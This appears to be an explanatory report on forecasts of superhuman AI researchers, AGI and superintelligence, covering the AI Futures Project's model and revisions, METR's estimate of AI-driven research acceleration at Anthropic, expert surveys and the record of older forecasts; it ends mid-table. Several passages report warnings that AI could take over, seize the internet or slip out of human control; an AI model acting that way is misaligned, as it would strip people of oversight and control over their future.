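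The second stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which could do all AI research without people. Besides programming, this requires "research taste", which is judgment about which directions to pursue, which experiments to run and what to learn from them. The length of this stage depends on how good AI's judgment is when programming becomes fully automated, how fast that judgment improves, and how much a project gains from instant programming if it still has to wait for scarce chips to run its experiments.

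The third stage is the intelligence explosion, if there is one. In this stage, AI advances from the superhuman researcher to a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then to superintelligence. In the model, a superintelligence must be twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional.

To judge how explosive the third stage would be, the authors examine whether each doubling of AI's contribution to the pace of research would take more or less time than the last if only research judgment improved. In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one. With the new model's median settings, each takes 1.2 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 19 months at a ratio of 0.7 and about 13 years at a ratio of 1.2. Growth in computing power would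 shorten the second figure, but progress would still be far slower than in the first case. The ratio was below 1 in 38 percent of the simulations, so the authors' uncertainty covers both outcomes.

Some of the model's inputs are measurements, including time horizons, past spending on computing power and past improvements in algorithms. Others are what the authors call "intuitive guesses". Nobody has measured what time horizon an automated coder would need. To estimate the ratio between doublings, the authors had to judge how much more a top researcher gets out of an experiment than a median one, how fast AI's research judgment improves, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. They used historical data for part of this, such as how fast AI systems moved through the human range on other measures, but they still had to assume that research judgment would behave similarly. A date for superintelligence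 also depends on the step from skill at AI research to general ability, and the authors describe their treatment of that step as very rough.

### Why the dates moved into the 2030s and back

The table uses the published dates. Its milestones differ from row to row, and a superhuman AI researcher is harder to build than an automated coder.

| Published | Source | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
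| April 2025 | *AI 2027* scenario | Superintelligence | early 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland's own view | Superhuman coder | median 2030 |
| December 2025 | Lifland's own view | Automated coder | median mid-2032 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo's own view | Automated coder | median about 2029 |
| August 2026 | Model with Kokotajlo's settings | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the update's authors | Superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 |

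When the December 2025 dates came out, the press treated them as a retreat. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), drawing on The Guardian, reported that superintelligence had moved to 2034 and quoted Kokotajlo's remark that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario. But slower progress explains only a small part of the change. With Lifland's settings, the median path to a superhuman coder had moved by five years, from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke this down as follows:

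- about two years because AI was now expected to speed up research less before programming was fully automated;
- about one year from new parameter estimates, partly because time horizons had grown more slowly than expected;
- about one year from slower projected growth in computing power and staff;
- about one year from counting the computing power that experiments need, which the old model had left out.

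The first item includes two outright faults. The *AI 2027* model contained an unnoticed assumption that software progress never gets harder. A bug also exaggerated how much AI would help in the years before the superhuman coder. Titotal had criticized how the model handled this help, which was one of its weakest parts. Correcting the model changed the forecast more than eight months of new evidence did, which is sobering for anyone who had relied on the 2027 date.

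Lifland's personal forecast was also much less precise than a median of mid-2032 suggests. He gave an automated coder a 10 percent chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 90 percent chance by 2085. His 80 percent range therefore extends past both ends of the popular range of 2040 to 2080, even though it is for a milestone earlier than superintelligence.

In August 2026 the authors changed their main input from time horizons to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. They assumed that the gain, meaning the uplift minus one, doubles at a steady pace:

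months until an automated coder = D × log₂((U₁ − 1) ÷ (U₀ − 1))

U₀ is today's uplift, U₁ is the uplift at which programming counts as automated, and D is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo estimated U₀ at 2, U₁ at 20 and D at five months, which gives about 21 months, or spring 2028. The full model is more complicated but behaves similarly.

The trouble is that nobody knows today's uplift. METR's experiments with programmers had suggested figures from about 1.04 to 1.2, while Anthropic's employees estimated an average of 4 in an April 2026 survey. Putting 1.04 into the formula moves the automated coder to spring 2030, and 4 moves it to autumn 2027. METR considers its own figures too low. METR (2026) explained that more and more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and these are probably the people it helps most. Employees of an AI company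 are likely to err in the other direction, and the research group Redwood Research raised doubts about their figure in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. (Mythos is an Anthropic model.)

The authors also clarified in August that their dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, some of them had made that assumption and others had left it open.

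### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its researchers had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 staff. They mainly concluded that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.)

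The estimate is based partly on an index that combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The index includes unreleased models; without them, the figure would be about 1.7. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI's help alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

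Unlike the 1.9, which was measured, the 80 percent is a judgment that outsiders can hardly check. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it from the public version, saying that the details could help other AI developers, as Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR's own team also disagreed about some points, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a company speeds up less than its individual employees do.

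METR also gave two reasons the doubling itself might be overstated. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI tends to improve fastest. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

A one-time improvement in training could also produce a steeper line for a while. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and links it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In December 2025, Kokotajlo expected such gains to fade once companies could no longer expand that kind of training so quickly. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, but does not think they explain why the fast pace has lasted. That argument is reasonable, but a year is a short time for distinguishing lasting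 acceleration from a temporary increase.

### The November 2026 update

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland's earlier median forecast for such a researcher was about 2030. The group also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

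The METR report was the biggest reason. In August, even the model's most aggressive version, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November. The forecasters therefore kept only the simulated futures in which AI was providing such a speed-up, and the median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those futures was February 2027. Adding the condition that the speed-up be only 1.2 in May 2026 made the dates later, because it selects futures in which AI's contribution is growing more slowly.

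Filtering simulations is a standard way to update a forecast, and it works well when the model is right and only its settings are uncertain. But when something happens to which a model gave a very low probability, the model itself may be wrong, and the few simulations that survive the filter might match the new figure for the wrong reasons. For example, if AI is unusually good at the easily checked tasks in Anthropic's index, the filter will mostly keep simulations in which AI's research judgment is already excellent. In the median surviving simulation, AI matched a median human researcher's judgment by September 2026. Lifland and colleagues examined several explanations for the model's failure but could not settle on one.

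They also tried simpler methods. Extending the recent trend in research judgment in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gave late 2027, and staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The agreement among these dates is weak evidence that they are right, because all of these methods depend heavily on one company's data. If Anthropic's index or its employees' reports overstate progress, several of the dates will be too early.

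Mowshowitz accepted most of the evidence but reached a different conclusion. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and says he would be surprised, but not shocked, if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Whether a slowdown happens may matter as much as the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry in September to slow down, and Lifland and colleagues also urge a pause. If they persuade enough people, 2027 will pass without a superhuman AI researcher and the forecast will remain untested.

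### What a model adds to a survey

The HLMI date in AI Impacts' surveys became much earlier in 2023, and nobody could say exactly why because respondents had not given their reasons. When the AI Futures Project delayed its date for a superhuman coder by five years, it could attribute each year to a particular change, and readers who disagreed with a change could undo it. A model's failures can also be informative. The forecast of less than 4 percent had clearly failed within three months, whereas a survey respondent who says 2060 makes no prediction that can be tested that soon.

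However, putting a guess into a formula doesn't make it more accurate. At the end of 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland were using the same model, had worked together for over a year and knew the same evidence, yet their medians for an automated coder were about three years apart. The inputs with the least data behind them matter most for forecasts of superintelligence. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he trusted the model less on the speed of an intelligence explosion than on when one would start, and he expected little evidence on that speed over the next year.

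## Whether experts agree on a date

Experts agree on a date only if most of their answers lie close together, and a median alone doesn't show whether they do. Suppose that 49 of 100 experts give AGI an even chance of arriving by 2030, another 49 say 2100, and two say 2050. The median is 2050, although only two experts gave that answer.

### The panel behind the date of 2050

The panel whose median forecast for AGI was 2050 is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025. It includes more than 300 experts from computer science, industry, economics and AI policy, and about 60 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions. Both groups answer a new set of questions, called a wave, roughly every month.

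In the eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether and when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The standard to beat is a professional at the 90th percentile, based on how well professionals performed in 2025, so it doesn't rise if people later get better at their jobs.

The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance of happening before 2100. If it happens, the median expert saw a 25 percent chance of it by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80 percent, but their median year was 2047.

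The unconditional median is the year in which the conditional chance, multiplied by 80 percent, reaches 50 percent:

conditional chance needed = 50% ÷ 80% = 62.5%

This is halfway between 50 and 75 percent, so a straight line from 2050 to 2065 reaches it in 2057 or 2058.

That date is approximate, mainly because the 80 percent and the 2050 are medians of answers to separate questions. An expert who gives AGI only a 50 percent chance before 2100 has an unconditional median of 2100, whatever year she gives for the conditional question. If many of the doubters gave similar odds, the panel's true median could differ noticeably from that date.

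The years 2039 and 2065 describe how unsure a typical expert is, not the range of expert opinion. A panel whose members all gave identical answers could produce the same two years. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's report on the first three waves, about half of the variation in the forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. When the institute asked what share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered by AI, the most optimistic quarter of experts said at least 50 percent and the least optimistic quarter said 10 percent or less.

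If AGI dates follow the same half-and-half pattern, full agreement among experts would reduce the uncertainty by less than a third. Suppose the experts' best guesses have a standard deviation of ten years, and each expert's uncertainty about her own guess also has a standard deviation of ten years. Variances add, so the combined standard deviation is √(10² + 10²), or about 14 years. If the experts then settled all their differences, it would fall only to ten years.

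### A share reported as a probability

The institute asks panelists to predict what the panel will say because it wants to score their forecasts later. This approach has already led to one error. In an early wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The institute asked what percentage of the panelists would choose this scenario in 2030, but it first reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance that the world would most closely match it.

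The difference sounds pedantic, but titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows that it can change the number a lot. Take a panelist who sees a 20 percent chance of rapid progress. She expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10 percent to choose it anyway if it doesn't:

expected share = 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

She could reasonably answer 26 percent, 10 percent if she gave the share she thinks most likely, or 20 percent if she took the question to be about her own beliefs. The institute's scoring rule rewards 26 percent, but the question ran to three and a half pages, and few people would work that out in the middle of a survey. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading the question.

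The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended asking about future votes on the grounds that people in 2030 may still disagree about which scenario came true. It also said the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that the rest of the report stands. He suggested also asking for each expert's own probability, which seems right because most readers want that number.

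The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids this problem by asking for a probability, but it still mixes an expert's beliefs about AI with her beliefs about her colleagues. If she expects AGI in 2040 and thinks the others will take five more years to agree that it has arrived, she should answer 2045. If she thinks impressive systems will convince them too early, she should give a date before 2040. She also has to imagine that the panel will still exist then, although the institute plans to run it only until 2028. The definition of AGI is also inconsistent. A footnote in the institute's summary defines it as a system that beats "top human performance" on most non-physical work, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile in the main text.

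### Dates from other groups

The table puts the panel next to other groups. The results are in different forms because the pollsters asked different questions.

| Who answered | When | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,580 AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | HLMI | 50% by 2042 |
| Metaculus forecasters | February 2026 | AGI, including robotics | 50% by 2033 |
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI able to automate over 90% of the job roles of 2025 | median 2033 |
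| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 50% by about 2057 |
| 103 AI researchers (Cybernews) | October 2026 | AGI | 66% say it exists or will within five years |
| The same 103 | October 2026 | Superintelligence | 13% say it is more than 25 years away |

Metaculus combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part. By February 2026, its AGI question had nearly 2,000 forecasts, and the combined forecast gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. In 2020, the median forecast put AGI fifty years away. But over the year before February 2026, both dates moved two years later.

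The safety leaders were attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on threats to human survival. They gave the year by which they saw a 50 percent chance that AI could do more than 90 percent of the roles in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The question was about feasibility, as in AI Impacts' surveys. Half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and all of them fell between 2027 and 2045. None of these groups comes closer to a consensus. Several respondents said they gave later years because the question included manual jobs, and one said that a question about computer work alone would have made the answer one to three years earlier.

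They are also the most heavily selected group. People who think AGI is a century away seldom choose careers preventing disasters it might cause, and those who worry mainly about the harms of present-day AI tend to attend different events. Readers of the results complained that the organizers had invited people who already shared certain ideas. The organizers replied that this was a fair description of an event about existential risk.

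In 2025 the AAAI published a report by 24 experienced researchers, together with a survey of 475 people, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. More than three-quarters of those surveyed thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI (Fortune, 2025). The question was about a method rather than a date, so a researcher who expected a new idea to produce AGI within a year could have agreed with the majority. The press nevertheless took the result as skepticism about early dates.

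Another survey of AI researchers also gave no time frame, as Tech Brew (2025) pointed out. Just over half thought that AI research would inevitably lead to AGI, and 24 percent disagreed. Denying that AGI is inevitable is a much weaker claim than saying superintelligence will never come, as a quarter of AAAI fellows told Etzioni.

Between October 1 and 9, 2026, the news site Cybernews asked directly about superintelligence in a survey of 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on the results, gives the definitions. The survey defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. It defined superintelligence as a system that considerably surpasses the best human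 experts across a wide range of intellectual fields.

Of the respondents, 22.3 percent said that AGI already existed, 24.3 percent expected it within two years and 19.4 percent in three to five years. Only 3.9 percent said that nobody could build it. For superintelligence, 5.9 percent said that it already existed, 20.6 percent expected it in six to ten years and 12.7 percent thought it might take more than 25. Playtech doesn't report the other answers about superintelligence, which make up about 61 percent of the total, so we can't calculate a median. But few respondents put superintelligence after 2051, unless many of the unreported answers were "never".

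Of the researchers surveyed, 52.4 percent thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66 percent said that AGI exists or will within five years, at least 18 percent must have held both views, so doubts about current methods don't always go with late dates. For superintelligence, 69.6 percent thought a breakthrough was necessary, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French report on the survey.

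The Cybernews survey is weak evidence about AI researchers in general. Even with a random sample of 103 people, each percentage could be off by up to ten points. Researchers with strong feelings were also probably more likely to answer. But sampling error can't explain a change this large since Etzioni's 2016 poll, in which two-thirds of the AAAI fellows put superintelligence more than 25 years away.

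### What prominent forecasters said in late 2026

Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed their dates on a podcast on November 27, 2026. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the host, Patel (2026), writes that he expected a debate but found they agreed on a lot. They differed mainly on the chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent and Erdil at 10 to 20 percent.

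Erdil traced the difference to one idea, a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI developers have a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Better AI finds ways to use them more efficiently, which produces still better AI, and so on until the developers have made perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil doesn't rule this out, but he thinks the evidence is too weak for high confidence. In terms of Davidson's model, the disagreement is at least partly about β, which measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

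Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will take over all of AI research in 2027, though it could be 2028 or 2029. Progress would then probably accelerate a lot, and he expects this to remove AI's remaining weaknesses fairly quickly, such as needing far more data than people do to learn. Erdil can accept much of this and still expect the acceleration to fade early.

Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, whereas Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Yet they agreed that the difference in their probabilities was not huge, and that either figure is high enough for governments to need a plan. A median can move a decade earlier when someone's probability for the next few years rises from 20 percent to just over 50. Despite his later date, Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the online store Steam and control robots that fold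 laundry at about human speed.

Other forecasters had moved toward Kokotajlo's position by then. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says he expects superintelligence by 2030, although he had spent the previous year and a half arguing that AI's poor ability to learn on the job limits its usefulness. Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, said in November that there was a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him and also Cotra, now at METR, who said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Her remark falls short of a forecast, because "naively" means that she doesn't fully trust the extrapolation.

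Mother Jones describes the fear of a disaster within months as an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom think in terms of a few years. It also notes that this circle is small and that Cotra and Christiano are married. When several of its members change their forecasts in the same month after reading the same METR report, that is much weaker evidence than several independent opinions would be.

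Christiano gave a series of talks at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, where he said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer the lectures are named after, said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than people had expected. Neither remark includes a probability, and a takeover is a different event from the arrival of superintelligence. Lifland worried that humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months. In the discussion that followed, collected by Mowshowitz, an OpenAI employee pointed out that some people use such phrases to mean human extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence.

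Leaders of AI companies have given early dates for longer. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI to be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, and Altman thought AGI would probably come during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put it five to ten years away, possibly nearer five. By September 2026 the same people were talking more about danger than about dates. Business Today's *Machine vs. man* (2026) reports that Amodei warned that AI agents could take over the internet within six months and called for a slower pace, and that Altman and Musk publicly agreed with him.

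Not every executive shares these expectations. Gizmodo's *Big tech says superintelligent AI is in sight. The average expert disagrees* notes that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd", and that Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce compared the excitement about AGI to hypnosis. Neither comment gives an alternative date.

Prominent skeptics seldom give a date either. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts of imminent superintelligence rely on tidy tests. He says data from inside OpenAI and Google show that the tasks AI can handle in real work are much shorter than those tests suggest, and that the gap grew between June and October. The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that can keep rising until it becomes superintelligence.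 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that his own argument depends on nothing more philosophical than that.

Someone who publishes an early date can still be very unsure of it. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, but in *My AI Opinions* he gives AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs a 25 percent chance by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045, which leaves 25 percent for later or never. He also sees a 50 percent chance that AI would then need more than ten years to take over half of those jobs. Kokotajlo was even less certain in January 2026, when his 80 percent range for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195.

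Few people publicly argue that AGI will arrive in the late 2050s, although the median LEAP expert forecasts it for then. People who expect AGI to take decades therefore appear mostly in survey results. They may rarely argue for a date because their case consists mainly of doubts about other people's arguments, and those doubts make a wide range of years plausible without favoring any one of them.

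### Why the groups differ

Different definitions explain part of the gap. Cybernews's standard for AGI is loose enough that more than a fifth of its respondents thought AI had already met it. LEAP's standard requires a system to beat strong professionals in every desk job, and counts as met only once most of the panel agrees that this has happened. But all 103 Cybernews respondents saw the same definition, and their answers still ranged from "already" to "never".

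The selection of forecasters matters at least as much as the wording of the question. Three groups have used the Metaculus definition of AGI, so wording can't explain their differences. In 2022, 33 superforecasters with no special interest in AI gave AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by about 2048. In 2023 Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters who had studied AI closely, gave it about 28 percent by 2030. The Metaculus forecasters, who 80,000 Hours thinks are also unusually interested in AI, gave it 25 percent by 2029. ChatGPT came out between the first two forecasts, and Samotsvety had brought its own dates forward since 2022, so selection doesn't explain all of the 18 years between them. It is also unclear which way to correct for selection, because people who study AI closely may know more, or they may have studied it because they already thought it would be important soon.

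Commercial interest is the most popular explanation for company leaders' early dates. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Fortune that businesses had made big investments that "have to pay off". He thought that even their warnings served to attract attention. This explanation was plausible in early 2025, but it fits less well with September 2026, when the call for a slowdown worried investors and lowered share prices while OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Sales also cannot explain why a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, gives some of the earliest dates, although a group that exists to warn about AI has its own reasons to think the danger is near.

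LEAP provides a rough test of whether different groups of experts agree. In the first three waves, the institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts, two groups at a time on each question. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8 percent) showed a statistically significant difference, compared with the roughly 5 percent expected by chance. Industry staff did not systematically expect faster progress. However, only 20 of the 76 worked for one of five leading AI companies, so the comparison is weak evidence about the people with the most to gain.

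Those 20 may also know things that others don't. Mowshowitz points out that anyone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Unreleased models' scores made that argument hard to defend. Outsiders cannot check much of the remaining evidence, because Anthropic withheld it. Cotra, whose organization wrote the report, said the debate needed far more and far better evidence.

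Access to information inside AI companies doesn't reliably lead to an earlier forecast. Erdil works at a leading AI company, where he presumably sees unreleased models, yet his median forecast for full automation is 2040. Naam's argument for slower progress also relies on data from inside companies. The evidence seems to leave a lot of room for judgment about whether gains on well-defined tasks will carry over to everything else.

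Forecasts also depend on when they are made, which is easier to overlook. In January 2026 the AI risk expert Malcolm Murray said that many people had moved their forecasts later over the past year because AI's abilities were so uneven, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. In August the AI Futures Project's forecasters wrote that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Less than three months later they moved their dates to 2027.

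LEAP's forecast of 2050 comes from April and May 2026, about six months before that shift. The institute's next wave, in May and June, was about catastrophes and other harms, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), its summary of the results, gives no new date for AGI. The panelists might name an earlier year now, though their forecasts tend to change slowly. In the first and eighth waves, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 in the nine months between those waves.

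### Who expects 2040 to 2080

None of these groups has given a range of 2040 to 2080 for superintelligence. Only Cybernews asked for a date, and the published shares are too incomplete to support one. The AI Futures Project's recent work mentions 2040 as a goal, not a forecast. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the group proposed that governments and companies delay superintelligence until then.

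Most of the groups that answered in 2026 expect human-level AI before the 2040 to 2080 range begins. The Metaculus forecasters and the safety leaders both have a median of 2033, and two-thirds of Cybernews's respondents chose 2031 or earlier. None of the 59 safety leaders named a year after 2045. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed had a median of 2042, just inside the range, but they answered in December 2024.

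The LEAP experts fit best, and even they fit loosely. Straight lines between their published figures, with the 80 percent condition included, give the following chances that most of the panel will agree that AGI exists:

| Period | Chance |
|---|---|
| By 2040 | about 22% |
| 2041 to 2080 | about 47% |
| After 2080 or never | about 31% |

In spring 2026, the typical LEAP expert thought it about as likely as not that most of the panel would recognize AGI by the late 2050s. Saying that "experts expect AGI between 2040 and 2080" would overstate the forecast, because the chance given to that period was slightly less than even.

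## How earlier forecasts have turned out

Nobody will be able to check the LEAP experts' forecast for decades, but the dates of many older AI forecasts have already passed. On Chalmers's list, Good forecast an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and Yudkowsky forecast a singularity by 2021, and neither happened in time. Two misses prove little, so it is more useful to look at larger collections of forecasts and at forecasts of smaller steps that AI has since taken.

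### Michie's poll of 1972

Some of the first AI researchers deserve their reputation for wild optimism. Open Philanthropy (2016) cites Moravec's account that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the "then-plausible" goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade.

Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, reported the earliest known poll in *Nature* (Michie (1973), *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*). Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists in or near the field answered it in 1972. One question was how many years it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, they were split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years.

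The median answer in Michie's survey was fifty years, which meant 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that almost all later surveys gave a shorter median, usually thirty to forty years. By 2015, only a little over a quarter of Michie's respondents had turned out to be wrong. Grace knew of just eleven other dated predictions from before 1980, so the field's reputation for early optimism rests on few examples. Those eleven were public statements, which tend to be more optimistic than survey answers.

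The 1972 median of 50 years now looks like a good guess. No AI system of 2022 matched an adult across most cognitive work, but if human-level AI arrives around 2030, the median will have been only eight years early. Some of that accuracy would be luck. The poll seems to have offered only five options, so a person who thought 35 years most likely may have chosen 50. The answers were also spread so widely that some were bound to be close. Michie wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress, and that he could only record samples of opinion.

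### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet error

The best known study of old AI forecasts is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). It used a database of 257 AI predictions, which two researchers had collected by searching literature published since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI or something close to it.

Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the 50 percent year if the forecaster gave the year by which the chance reached 50 percent. If a forecaster gave a date only for superintelligence, or only for an AI slightly below the human level, Armstrong used that date unchanged. He thought this did little harm because such cases were few and split roughly evenly between the two kinds.

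The forecast dates often differed by fifty years. But many forecasts looked a similar number of years ahead, with 34 of the 95 placing human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. The usual explanation is that twenty years is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but far enough away that nobody will check the forecast during the forecaster's career. A similar saying, Platt's law, puts the interval at thirty years.

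The cluster of forecasts around twenty years suggests that many forecasters chose a date that felt comfortably far off instead of weighing evidence about AI. It doesn't show that the most recent forecasts were wrong, because people who always predict human-level AI in twenty years will be wrong only until it really is twenty years away. A forecast of "16 to 25 years" made in 2010 covered 2026 to 2035, and many well-informed people now expect human-level AI in those years.

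Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, was a mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. The comparison had apparently used a column recording the basis of each prediction, in which 62 entries read "expert authority", the same as the number of experts in the paper. So a computer scientist who argued from a model could count as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted computer scientists could count as an expert. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) confirmed the error in a post with the same title, and noted that Grace could find it only because he and Armstrong had made their data public.

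Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, by the forecaster's field:

| Group | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

These percentages are based on small numbers, but the groups clearly differ. AGI researchers were about as optimistic as futurists and much more so than other AI researchers. The same gap appeared in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The table can't show which group was more accurate, because most of the dates were still in the future.

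Armstrong and Sotala also found that the 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest, and took this as a sign that newer forecasts had the same biases. But a forecast made in 1990 could have failed by 2012 only if its predicted date was no more than 22 years away. The failed predictions had to be fairly short-range, so some resemblance to the cluster at 16 to 25 years was inevitable.

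### Dates within a forecaster's lifetime

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the suspicion that futurists choose dates they could live to see. In 1993 the MIT researcher Pattie Maes plotted when some of her colleagues expected people to copy their minds into computers, and the dates fell around each colleague's seventieth birthday. Kelly later turned this into the Maes–Garreau law, named after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau.

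For 55 of the predictions, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Of those predicted dates, 12, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after it, about 17 percent would have fallen in that window. Any tendency for forecasters to choose dates near their own expected death is therefore small, if it exists.

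This is good evidence against the strict version of the law, in which predicted dates cluster at the very end of the forecaster's life. It is weaker evidence against the looser suspicion that forecasters prefer dates within their lifetimes, because someone who hopes AI will save them from death would be just as happy with a date twenty years earlier.

### Kurzweil's score

Kurzweil is easier to check than most futurists because he has published long lists of short-range predictions. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009 and 2019 in detail. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil graded his own predictions for 2009. Of the 147, he judged 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and three wrong. The first two groups make up the 86 percent that his admirers often quote.

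Armstrong thought someone else should grade the forecasts, so for *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) he divided the same forecasts into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, gave harsher ratings. Volunteers later graded the predictions for 2019 in the same way, and Slashdot reported the percentages.

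| Who graded | Year predicted | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
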